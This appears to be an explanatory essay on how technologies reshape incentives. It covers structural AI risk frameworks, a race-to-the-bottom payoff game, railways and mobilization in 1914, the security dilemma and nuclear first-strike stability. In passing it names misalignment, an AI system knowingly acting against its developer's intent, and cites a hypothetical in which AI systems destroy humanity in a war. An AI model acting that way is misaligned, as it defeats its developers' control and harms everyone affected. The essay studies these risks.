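# How New Technologies Change Incentives and Strategic Environments

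## Two ways to assess a new technology

The direct effects of a new technology are what it enables its users to do, for good or ill. They may be able to do things they could not do before, or do old things faster and at lower cost. A technology can also have structural effects, which are changes in the incentives and constraints that decision-makers face, including those who never use it. For example, a shopkeeper who doesn't sell online still has to set prices against competitors who do, and a general whose enemy can move an army in a week has less time for diplomacy than one whose enemy needs two months.

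Structural effects matter because they can lead competent people with decent aims to make harmful decisions. Scholars have argued that railways had this effect on Europe's governments in 1914, and that nuclear arsenals had it on the superpowers. Others have made similar arguments about high-speed trading, the ranking of posts on social media, competition among companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and the replacement of workers by machines. Such arguments are harder to check than claims about direct effects. It is easy to see what a locomotive does, but to show that it changed a minister's calculations, a historian needs evidence of what the minister believed and some idea of what he would have done without it.

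Much of the current vocabulary comes from AI policy research in the late 2010s that tried to classify the ways AI might cause harm.

### Misuse, accident and the last step

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported that the prevailing approach was to divide the risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the risk that someone uses a technology unethically or to do harm on purpose, for instance by faking a video of a politician. People who worry about misuse try to keep dangerous tools from those who would misuse them, and some have proposed reviewing AI research before its publication. Accident risk is the risk that a technology behaves in ways its makers or users did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. To reduce this risk, engineers usually try to make systems easier to understand and less likely to fail badly in unfamiliar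 conditions.

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe thought this division useful but too narrow. An analyst who looks for a culprit or a malfunction finds only the last step in what is often a much longer chain of causes, and then recommends measures aimed at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on obviously dangerous devices, or punishment for offenders. One of their examples was the much-debated argument that Europe's railways helped cause the First World War, although nobody misused them and the trains ran as intended.

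Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which means examining any risk by asking which incentives and constraints made the harmful choice likely. It includes a counterfactual test of how far the risk would fall if one person had acted differently. In a standard case of misuse, a different motive or a locked door would have stopped the offender. In a standard accident, a more patient or more competent engineer would have caught the fault. In many other situations, the risk would stay about the same because someone else in the same position would have done much the same thing. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

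The test's result depends on whether it is applied to a single event or to the rate at which such events occur, so anyone who applies it has to say which they mean. If a fraudster clones a voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings, that fraud would not have happened without him. But if voice cloning has made this sort of fraud cheap and profitable, somebody else will commit the next one, and removing him would barely change the yearly total. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also don't specify how small a change in risk must be to count as small.

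For the technology itself, they suggest asking:

- Does it make defensive and offensive actions overlap, so that others cannot easily tell a cautious actor from an aggressive one?
- Does it create capabilities that have both peaceful and harmful uses and that could spread easily?
- Does it make people less sure of the facts, or more likely to misread one another?
- Does it give someone a new way to profit at the public's expense, or to gain performance by giving up safety?
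- Does it make competition look more like a contest in which the winner takes everything?

A yes to one of these questions is a reason to look further, but it proves nothing by itself. Two of the questions concern what people can perceive, which is easy to overlook. Competitors who wrongly believe a race is winner-take-all can feel as much pressure as they would if it were.

### Influence in both directions

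Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask separately how technology affects structure and how structure affects technology. The distinction is useful because the two questions require different evidence.

Their main example of technology's effect on structure is nuclear deterrence. Better data processing might let one state find and destroy another's retaliatory forces, which could tempt frightened governments to strike early in a crisis. AI would then have raised the odds of war even if no AI system were used in the fighting. They describe a similar pressure in computer security. If AI strengthens attackers more than defenders, governments have more reason to break into one another's networks before a conflict begins, and to escalate quickly once one does. Their economic examples likewise require neither a malfunction nor malicious intent. If AI gives large companies a growing cost advantage, markets tend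 toward monopoly. If it makes machines cheaper than workers, employers replace workers with machines, and if it makes personal data easier to collect and sell, people have less privacy.

Structure affects technology through the conditions under which people build and deploy it, and these conditions can contribute to events that look like plain accidents. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found that engineers had switched off its emergency brake, partly for fear of looking bad beside competitors. Military planners face similar pressure. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that autonomous weapons carry serious accident risks, and thought the United States would adopt them only if adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from machine speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for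 more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and that companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Competition is only one part of structure. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019) lists eight structural sources of risk from AI, including high uncertainty, unclear responsibility and achievements that nobody can reverse, with competitive incentives last. Still, competition is the easiest source to specify exactly.

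### A two-player example

Two rivals each choose to work carefully or fast, without knowing the other's choice. Each rival's payoff, meaning what it gains or loses, depends on both choices, and higher is better. Before the new technology arrives, each gets 3 if both work carefully. If one works fast and the other carefully, the fast one gets 2 and the careful one gets 1. If both work fast, each gets 0.

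The technology's only effect is then to add 2 to the payoff of a player who is alone in front and subtract 2 from the payoff of the player left behind.

| First player, second player | Payoffs before | Payoffs after |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, Careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Fast, Careful | 2, 1 | 4, −1 |
| Careful, Fast | 1, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Fast, Fast | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Before the change, Careful is the better choice whatever the other player does. It yields 3 instead of 2 against a careful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a fast one. After the change, Fast is better in both cases, yielding 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival and 0 instead of −1 against a fast one. So both players go Fast and get 0, where they used to get 3. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The players are no greedier or less competent than before. They would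 still get 3 each if both were careful, but neither can bring about that outcome alone.

We can apply the counterfactual test by replacing one player with someone who always plays Careful on principle. The other player still goes Fast and gets 4, while the principled player gets −1. If a single fast player can bring about the danger, the replacement achieves nothing, and the principled player scores one point less than the player they replaced.

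A fine works better, provided it applies to both players. If going Fast brings a fine of more than 1, Careful again becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. Both return to 3, and nobody pays the fine. If only one player faces the fine, that player switches to Careful and falls behind the other, who still goes Fast. This is the reasoning behind Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim that shifting everyone's behavior together is often the most effective policy, and sometimes the only one. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can impose such a fine if regulators have the money and competence. Countries have no authority above them, so they would have to agree on what the problem is and where to draw the lines, then find technical means to monitor compliance and political means to punish cheating.

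The size of the change matters as well as its direction. Fast beats Careful against a careful rival only if the bonus for being alone in front is more than 1, and against a fast rival only if the penalty for being left behind is more than 1. A technology that raises both by a half changes nobody's choice. If only the bonus passes 1, Careful is the best reply to a fast rival, so one player chooses Fast and the other chooses Careful.

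When only the penalty passes 1, as with *b* at 0 and *c* at 2, two careful players are content to stay as they are, but so are two fast ones, since a player who slowed down alone would lose a point. Neither player wishes to win the race, and each goes Fast only out of fear, when the other seems more likely than not to do the same. Reassurance can solve that problem. With both numbers at 2, as in the table, reassurance is useless because a player who is certain that the other will be Careful has the most to gain from going Fast.

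How far real competitors behave like this is an empirical question. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants could choose a safe or an unsafe way of developing a technology. They often chose the unsafe way in every version of the game, including the one with the highest private risk, and the paper attributes this to its advantage in speed and payoff. That supports the basic mechanism, though only in a laboratory game with fixed rules. Outside the laboratory, the payoffs themselves are disputed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that individually rational competition can leave everyone less safe but doesn't always, because liability, coordination and the rewards for reliable products can all change the result. A buyer who will pay more for a tested product, for instance, adds to the payoff for Careful. The example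 also leaves out an incentive to rush. Its players bear all the harm from their own haste, whereas real companies and governments often pass much of it on to people who have no say in the decision.

### A perspective or a category

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone argue that "structural" describes first of all a perspective one can take on any risk, including a textbook accident or misuse. Some writers had taken Zwetsloot and Dafoe to be adding a third kind of risk alongside misuse and accident, which Clarke and Whittlestone consider a mistake. For example, companies may release models that others can abuse because publishing brings prestige. The abuse still counts as misuse, even though the incentive to publish is a structural cause of the release.

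Clarke and Whittlestone therefore think it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the risk from AI is structural. Suppose investigators examine 100 disasters and conclude that 80 would not have happened without somebody's malice or carelessness, and that 70 would not have happened without competitive pressure. Both figures can be right, because 50 of the disasters needed both, so the "shares" add up to 150 percent. Removing competitive pressure would have prevented 70 disasters, but that does not mean other causes account for only the remaining 30. Clarke and Whittlestone recommend asking instead how important structural causes are for a given risk, and how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

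They do allow for two groupings, one for each direction of influence. The first contains AI risks with structural causes, and the second contains risks that do not look like AI risks but that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war. Both groupings overlap with misuse and accident. They also grant that someone could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, as long as the person states this definition and accepts that its borders will be vague.

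David Krueger, an AI researcher, objected to the original pair of terms for a different reason. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) is about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Krueger says that "accident" suggests an effect that nobody could have predicted, while "misuse" suggests a supervillain. He instead expects that developers will know of a danger and accept it, because most people are somewhat selfish and will trade a little risk to the world for a large benefit to themselves. He does not consider a known side effect an accident. He had raised the same objection in a comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post, which described the Uber crash as partly an accident. He thought the engineers must have realized that their decision would probably make the car less safe.

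Several researchers defended the word "accident". John Wentworth replied that industrial accidents usually come from painfully obvious risks that somebody failed to mitigate. Steven Byrnes pointed to the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, which used the word in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah argued that "structural" sounds as if no person or company did wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger conceded that this was a good point but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

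The defenders have the better examples on the connotations of "accident", but Krueger was mainly objecting to the dichotomy, and he seems to be right about that. Byrnes agreed, and gave the example of two countries whose AI systems destroy humanity in a war between them, though each side wanted only to win. The players in the table above are in the same position. They can foresee the bad result from the payoffs, but neither set out to cause it. Lawyers have long made finer distinctions. A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists five grades: intent, a known side effect, recklessness, negligence and true accident. The middle three describe people who knew of a danger or should have known, and they don't fit either category of a two-way division.

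Many writers still use structure as a category. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) defines structural risks as those that stem from interactions within a system, such as the way its rules shape the incentives of the people in it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts the dangers of highly capable AI into misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks, where "no single agent is at fault". The company sorts them this way because stopping a hostile user takes different tools from stopping a misaligned AI. It then concentrates on misuse and misalignment, because structural risks are a much bigger category and often each need a custom approach. This is a reasonable division of labor among engineers, but when competition drives a company to skimp on its defenses against misuse,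 the failure counts as misuse and the competition is left for others to address.

Categories also affect what people say about the evidence. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of software tools for AI systems that carry out tasks, reports that structural risks from such systems are mostly theoretical so far. This makes sense for the harms the researchers had in mind, which would come from replacing human operators with imperfect substitutes on a large scale, but not for incentives, which affected the companies releasing these systems from the first day. Experts face the same difficulty when they rate risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, listed "competitive dynamics" as a separate risk. One participant revised their scores after reflecting that competition can lead to quite severe harms, including catastrophes from cutting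 corners on safety. By that reasoning, a single catastrophe can raise the scores of two risks.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides the risks differently, into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Systemic risks arise as AI becomes part of larger social, economic and political systems. The paper treats "risk amplifiers" separately, as things that make every category more likely and more severe. Competitive pressure fits that description well. An amplifier is a cause common to all the categories, which is close to what Clarke and Whittlestone mean by a perspective.

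### Maas's six types of problem

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and AI, has developed the most detailed scheme that treats structural change as one category of problem among several. It began in his 2020 doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*. In *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021), Maas argued that regulators should look beyond the technology to the changes in society that its uses make possible, and that six "problem logics" recur across fields as different as policing and finance. His book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* followed in 2025. *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) lists the six as ethical challenges, security threats, physical safety risks, structural changes, common benefits, and disruption of governance, in which AI undermines the law's content, procedures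 or political support.

Security threats correspond roughly to misuse, and safety risks to accidents. The list is meant to help a regulator identify which logic prevails in a given case and choose legal instruments that suit it. Rayón-Viña thinks this is better than generic lists of principles, but doubts that many public administrations have the analysts or the coordination to apply this approach.

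Another difficulty is that a shift in incentives, which belongs under structural changes, can produce harms that belong under other headings, such as safety risks, security threats and ethical challenges. In the two-player example, the payoffs don't specify what "Careful" means, so the same change in payoffs can lead to different kinds of harm. Suppose the players are two companies that sell voice cloning. If Careful means months of testing, a company that gives it up ships a product that fails, and the regulator sees a safety risk. If it means checking who the customers are, giving it up lets fraudsters get the tool, and the regulator sees a security threat. If it means asking people for consent before copying their voices, the harm is an ethical one.

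Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, generalizes the point as "value erosion", the loss of anything worth having because competitors who give it up gain an advantage. Cutting corners on safety is one example, and a society can lose privacy, equality or the sustainable use of resources in the same way. Regulators can miss value erosion because it usually looks like a narrower problem. A complaint about stolen voices, for example, looks like a matter for privacy law, and a rule on consent may well settle it. But companies would still gain from being first, and they could save time by testing less instead.

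## Railways and the outbreak of war in 1914

Railways let armies move and supply far more men, much faster, than they could by road. Prussia showed how useful this was in its quick victory over France in 1870, and Europe's general staffs spent the following decades building their war plans around railways. Before a large war, a government had to mobilize, which meant calling up its reservists, equipping them and taking them to the frontier, by 1914 mostly by train.

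Railways shortened the time a government could safely wait before mobilizing. If a neighbor could have its whole army at the border within weeks, a country that mobilized late might lose before its own troops were in place. It was also hard to mobilize only part of an army, or to stop partway, because so many trains shared the same lines that changing some would disrupt the rest. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were referring to this when they wrote of speedy, all-or-nothing mobilization decisions.

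### From July 24 to August 4

On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and, with German backing, sent it a harsh ultimatum on July 23. Serbia looked to Russia for protection, and Russia was allied with France.

Germany's war plan made the timing of other countries' preparations critical. The historian Marc Trachtenberg explains in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum on the war's origins, that the Schlieffen Plan relied on Germany's ability to mobilize faster than Russia. Most of the German army would go west and try to defeat France before turning to Russia, leaving the eastern border lightly defended in the meantime. If Russia got a head start, Germany would have to divide its army and could not attack France decisively.

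On July 24 and 25, Russian ministers decided to stand by Serbia even if that meant war, and approved preparations that would speed up a later mobilization. They tried to keep these preparations secret, which Trachtenberg takes as a sign that they knew the risk. On July 27 the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told the German ambassador that there must be a way to punish Serbia while sparing its sovereignty. It is still unclear what terms he would have accepted. At about the same time, he told his ambassador in Paris that Russia would reject any pressure for moderation.

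The Germans found out about the Russian preparations anyway. On July 28, the day Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, warned that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day. On July 29, Russia ordered a partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary only. Until then, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had assumed the Russians were bluffing. At three in the morning on July 30, he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, had warned Germany that Britain would probably join a general war, and had offered to obtain satisfaction for Austria-Hungary through mediation.

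Russia ordered general mobilization that same day. On July 31 Grey went further and was ready to promise that Britain would stay out if France and Russia rejected a reasonable German proposal. But the Italian historian Luigi Albertini, whom Trachtenberg quotes, wrote that Berlin had probably learned of the Russian order before Grey drafted his telegram. Germany declared war on Russia on August 1 and on France on August 3, and its troops invaded Belgium on August 4.

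Van Evera (1984) points out in *The Cult of the Offensive* that Germany's army could not mobilize and then stand still, as an army in principle can, partly because its plan called for an attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège at the very start. Nearly all the leaders he quotes on delay thought that a day or two mattered. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his cabinet that once Germany began to prepare, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Moltke told the Austrians on July 30 that every hour of delay made things worse.

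### The security dilemma

Leaders who talk like this may be planning a conquest, or they may be afraid. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explains how frightened states can end up behaving like greedy ones. His starting point is that many of the steps a state takes to be safe make other states less safe. For example, a state that builds a navy to protect its shipping can also use it to blockade its neighbors, even if it has no plan to do so.

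Railways could have the same effect. In 1903 a British officer wrote a memorandum about building a line to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage, while Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone built. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a lot of money. He favored building because even that was better than letting Russia build alone. Jervis notes that the officer never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build, which would have saved both of them the money.

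In Jervis's basic model, a group of hunters will all eat well if they trap a stag together. Each is tempted to chase a rabbit only because someone else might do so first and leave him with nothing. This matches the version of the two-player game above in which only the penalty for being left behind is large, so each player goes Fast out of fear. In Jervis's theory, how strong that fear should be depends on two conditions.

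The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack and take territory compared with how easy it is to defend and hold it. Jervis asks two questions about it. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces. If it can spend less, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies out. If it must spend more, the race continues. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or to absorb the first blow. If striking first is better, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted. Nuclear weapons create the same danger if each side's missiles are vulnerable to the other's, but not if both sides could still retaliate after an attack.

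The other condition is whether observers can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. If they can, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming anyone, and others can recognize an aggressor by what it buys. Forts are the clearest defensive case because they cannot advance. Russia's railways had a wider gauge than its neighbors', which made supply harder both for an invader and for a Russian army advancing abroad. Most track is ambiguous, since the same line can carry troops to attack a border or to defend it.

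Together these conditions produce four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive postures** | Doubly dangerous. Attack is the best protection, and peaceful states arm as aggressors do. | The dilemma exists, but states can often find compatible policies. Jervis thinks most of history was like this. |
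| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get a warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces. |

### Where 1914 belongs

Jervis thinks Europe's leaders believed they were in something close to the doubly dangerous world. Prussia's wars under Otto von Bismarck had been short, cheap and decisive, and observers assumed the next war would be too. Governments therefore secured allies in advance and reacted sharply to one another's military budgets. When war seemed likely, each side thought whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization and gain a permanent advantage.

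The war proved them wrong, as trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis concludes that Europe would have been in the doubly stable world if its leaders had understood their own technology. Germany could have protected itself on both sides with strong defenses, and France could have made its frontier almost impregnable.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same article, where Jervis says that for most of the period between 1871 and 1914 nobody could have distinguished Europe's offensive strategies and weapons from its defensive ones. This would put the actual situation in 1914 in the top right of the table. The two statements are compatible if he means that better-informed leaders would have bought different things, such as more fortifications and fewer forces for invasion, and that these would have been easy to recognize as defensive.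 Railways alone seem to fit better in the top right, because track remained ambiguous and Van Evera lists railways, with barbed wire and the machine gun, among the inventions that strengthened defenders. A defender can rush reserves to a threatened sector along lines it still controls, while an attacker moves further from its own railheads as it advances.

The best evidence that beliefs affected behavior is that navies and armies acted differently. Naval commanders knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns made it foolish to attack a fleet in its harbor, so when war came each navy prepared to defend itself. In the same week, the same governments sent their armies toward each other as fast as the railways could carry them. A general appetite for war would not explain why the armies advanced while the navies stayed on the defensive.

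### War by timetable

Historians have argued about the war's origins for over a century, and 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes each consensus as fragile and short-lived. One popular account blames military schedules. Barbara Tuchman wrote in 1962 that heads of state tried to back away at the last moment but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward," and the English historian A. J. P. Taylor called his 1969 book *War by Timetable*.

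Trachtenberg doubts such claims, which he says have always been attractive because they excuse the politicians. He points out that the Russians, like everyone else, understood that a German response to their preparations could lead to rapid escalation. A Russian document of November 1912 had even recommended using clever diplomacy to calm the enemy's fears while the preparations went ahead. On July 30 France advised Russia to say it was slowing its preparations for the sake of peace, but to continue them.

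He also finds it astonishing how little thought any government gave to the terms of a settlement. If there was no serious peace proposal before July 29, mobilization by rail can hardly have cut one short. And it was the military measures that finally got the politicians negotiating. Bethmann Hollweg demanded a settlement because Russia had begun to mobilize, and otherwise he might have gone on assuming that Russia was bluffing. So we can't assume that diplomacy would have gone on as before without the military pressure.

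Trachtenberg accepts part of the timetable argument. He considers it "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilization cut short a political process that would normally have ended in agreement, but he thinks people take the point too far. Russia moved in three stages, with secret preparations, then a partial mobilization and then a general one. That is more gradual than "all-or-nothing" suggests, although the partial stage lasted only about a day.

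Two other contributors to the forum think even this overstates the importance of the mobilizations. Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, because this might be its last good chance to fight before Russia became too strong. In his view, France and Russia mobilized only because they saw that war was days away, so the order of the mobilizations is a distraction. Stephen Schuker largely agrees. If they are right, the railways affected when the war began more than whether it happened. Bethmann Hollweg's demand on July 30 is hard to reconcile with this view, since a government that wanted a continental war had little reason to press its ally to settle. But German leaders were anxious for Russia to take the blame, and a late show of restraint would have helped.

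### The cult of the offensive

Van Evera blames a belief in the advantage of attacking. He argues that this "cult of the offensive" spread through Europe's armies and then through its politicians and public, even though wars in South Africa and Manchuria had shown how strong defenders had become. The French general Ferdinand Foch, for example, offered a badly flawed mathematical proof that better guns help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. Foch left out that defenders are usually behind cover, while attackers are crossing open ground.

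Van Evera says such beliefs made preemptive and preventive war more likely. Preemption means striking because an enemy attack seems imminent, and he extends it to mobilizing first when mobilization sets off a war. Preventive action means striking now because a rival will probably be stronger later. When attack seems easy, even a small lead in troops seems enough to take a lot of territory, so a rival's head start and its future growth both become more frightening. He admits that nobody can establish the motives of July 1914 for certain, but he infers them from what leaders said about delay and from the secrecy of their preparations, which would have been pointless unless they thought a few days' lead mattered.

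This account is weakest on how confident the German generals were. Van Evera cites a report that the general staff expected to beat France within four weeks. But Trachtenberg cites later research by Stig Förster showing that Moltke had predicted in 1905 that a war with France alone would be long and exhausting. Studies within the general staff had concluded that the Schlieffen Plan's goal of surrounding and annihilating the French army was unachievable. So at least some of the men who pressed for war did not expect a quick victory.

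Germany's leaders were worried about the future. Bethmann Hollweg later admitted that the war had been, in a sense, preventive, because the military had told him that Germany could still fight without losing but would not be able to in two years. Russia was rebuilding its army, and its plans included strategic railways. Unfinished railways may thus have added to the pressure as much as those already running. French generals were thinking along similar lines. Joffre's deputy, Édouard de Castelnau, wrote on July 30 that France would never find a better strategic occasion.

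### The theory beyond 1914

A theory that explains one war after the fact may explain others poorly. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) examined four developments: railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. Lieber found that technology can occasionally favor offense or defense, but that leaders' beliefs about the offense-defense balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. If this is right, it weakens both Jervis's and Van Evera's explanations of 1914, since they depend on those beliefs.

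Lieber later expanded the argument into a book, *War and the Engineers*, which holds that railway mobility could serve defensive as well as offensive political goals. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly finds the book largely persuasive but objects that Lieber separates technology from military organization and doctrine, while Van Evera does not. The objection is a good one in the case of 1914. Germany's railways were dangerous only in combination with its plan to invade Belgium, so a test that leaves out the plan also leaves out much of what Van Evera was trying to explain. In *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, Walton (2019) warns of the opposite risk, that military historians can tacitly treat technology as the driving force.

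Others have criticized the theory more broadly. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) examines Jervis's claim that easier and more effective attack makes competition fiercer. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser 1997), an earlier version of that paper argued that the frequency of war in broad historical periods contradicts the theory's predictions. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, as Jervis would expect. But as attack gets easier, their welfare first falls and then rises.

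Jervis himself notes that the theory cannot easily explain how the same powers avoided war in a series of earlier crises. They had railways and offensive ideas then too. So the balance, real or imagined, at most raised the odds of war.

### What the railways changed

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test is whether the danger would have been much the same with someone else in charge. The result here is mixed. Any German chief of staff committed to the Schlieffen Plan would have been alarmed by Russia's preparations, but different Russian leaders might not have made them. Pyotr Stolypin, Russia's leading minister until 1911, insisted that the country must avoid war, and his successor, whom the Tsar dismissed in early 1914, took much the same view. General Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilization section, later wrote that war could have been avoided at the time if other men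 had been in charge of the Russian military. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the railways caused the war.

Railways also had real effects that did not depend on anyone misunderstanding them. Germany could mobilize faster than Russia, and its lead shrank with every day that Russia prepared in secret. Given his plan, Moltke had good reason to worry about delay. The mistake was adopting a plan that could use this lead only by attacking France at once. If Germany had planned to hold both frontiers, Russian mobilization would still have been unwelcome, but Bethmann Hollweg could have waited for Grey's telegram.

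The best-supported claim is therefore the intermediate one, that railways and the plans generals had built on them narrowed governments' choices in the last days of July. It is harder to say what a slower crisis would have achieved. Albertini thought Grey's words would have been decisive six or seven days earlier. But governments began to look for a compromise only when war was close, and they might well have wasted an extra week.

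The pressure to move first later eased, without any change in the railways. After 1918 Britain and France expected defense to dominate, and in September 1939 the armies on the Western Front rushed to defensive positions instead of attacking. Jervis points out that the Allies might have been able to attack successfully while the German army was busy in Poland, but they believed so firmly in the defense that they never seriously considered it.

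## Nuclear arsenals and the fear of a first strike

In 1914 Europe's general staffs believed that whoever moved first would gain a lasting advantage. A government that launches nuclear missiles first gains such an advantage only if it destroys almost all of its enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. Nuclear powers have therefore spent heavily to hide, bury and disperse their weapons, so that enough would survive an attack to retaliate. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike. While both sides have it, attacking is close to suicidal, and neither has much reason to hurry in a crisis.

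Software that sorts satellite images helps analysts find trucks faster. If some of those trucks carry an adversary's missiles, both governments have more reason to fear each other in a crisis, even though the software never fires a weapon.

### What it takes to strike second

In the 1950s many commentators assumed that nuclear weapons would prevent war once both superpowers had them. One journalist wrote that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Russian attack would still be folly. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, replied that this assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. He estimated that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack, even if the ten were kept at separate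 sites in extremely strong shelters.

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles a retaliatory force must clear. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the enemy's defenses, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. An attacker can concentrate on whichever hurdle is hardest for the defender, so a technology that only jams radios may matter as much as a better missile. Clearing one hurdle can also make another harder to clear. For example, scattering weapons and decentralizing control over them help a force survive but make accidents more likely in peacetime.

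### The burglar and the seagull

A secure second strike removes the reward for attacking. Without one, two governments that both want peace may still go to war because each fears the other will attack first. The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed this possibility in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In the book, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar expects him to.

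Schelling built a game to test whether small suspicions can feed on each other until one side attacks, and found that between players who calculate, suspicion either adds nothing to the risk of war or makes war certain. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a simultaneous attack is worth 0, and a surprise attack gives 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. Each side also has some chance, known to both, of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 20 percent on both sides, each still does better by holding back and knows that the other does too, so mutual suspicion adds nothing to the 20 percent. If the chance exceeds 50 percent for even one side, the other attacks in self-defense, and the first, expecting this, attacks too.

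Fear builds up gradually, even between rational governments, once they depend on warning systems. A radar operator can mistake a plane for a seagull or a seagull for a plane, and on a given budget he can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A government that becomes more worried about an attack will tell its officers to act on weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other government reason to loosen its own standards, and the cycle repeats.

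Better equipment could reduce both errors at once, which is one argument for using AI in early warning. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), on automation in nuclear forces, presents this argument alongside the more common view that such automation is highly dangerous. Pessimists can point to VRYAN, a program the Soviet Union built to estimate the risk of an American first strike.

### The threshold for striking first

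Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its enemy is about to strike. If it strikes first, it suffers a loss of *L1* from whatever retaliation gets through. If it waits and the enemy strikes, it loses *L2*, and if it waits and the enemy does nothing, it loses nothing. The expected loss from waiting is therefore *p* × *L2*, and striking first looks better once

*p* > *L1* / *L2*.

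If *L2* is 100 and the enemy has a secure second strike, *L1*, the loss from attacking first, might still be 95. The government should then wait unless it is more than 95 percent sure that an attack is coming. If better targeting would let it destroy most of the enemy's missiles, cutting *L1* to 40, the threshold falls to 40 percent, even though the government is no more aggressive and the enemy is no more likely to attack.

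Schelling's own criterion gives the same result. It compares the loss from attacking when one should have waited, here 40, with the loss from waiting when one should have attacked, here 100 minus 40, or 60. The break-even odds are 40 to 60, a probability of 40 percent.

The enemy also knows that a suspicion that used to be harmless might now lead to an attack, so it may put its forces on higher alert or let junior commanders launch if they lose contact with headquarters. Both measures make a mistaken launch more likely, which raises *p* for the government with the better aim. If *p* rises from 10 to 20 percent while the threshold falls from 95 to 40, nobody attacks yet, but the margin shrinks from 85 points to 20. The side with the weaker aim has little to gain from a deliberate first strike, since its opponent's missiles remain hard to destroy, so it adds to the danger mainly through its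 precautions.

In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) of RAND used the American and Soviet arsenals of the time to compare how badly each side would fare by striking first and by waiting. They found no undue instability. They also found that just cutting the number of weapons does little for stability and may even reduce it, because the types of weapons and how they are based matter more.

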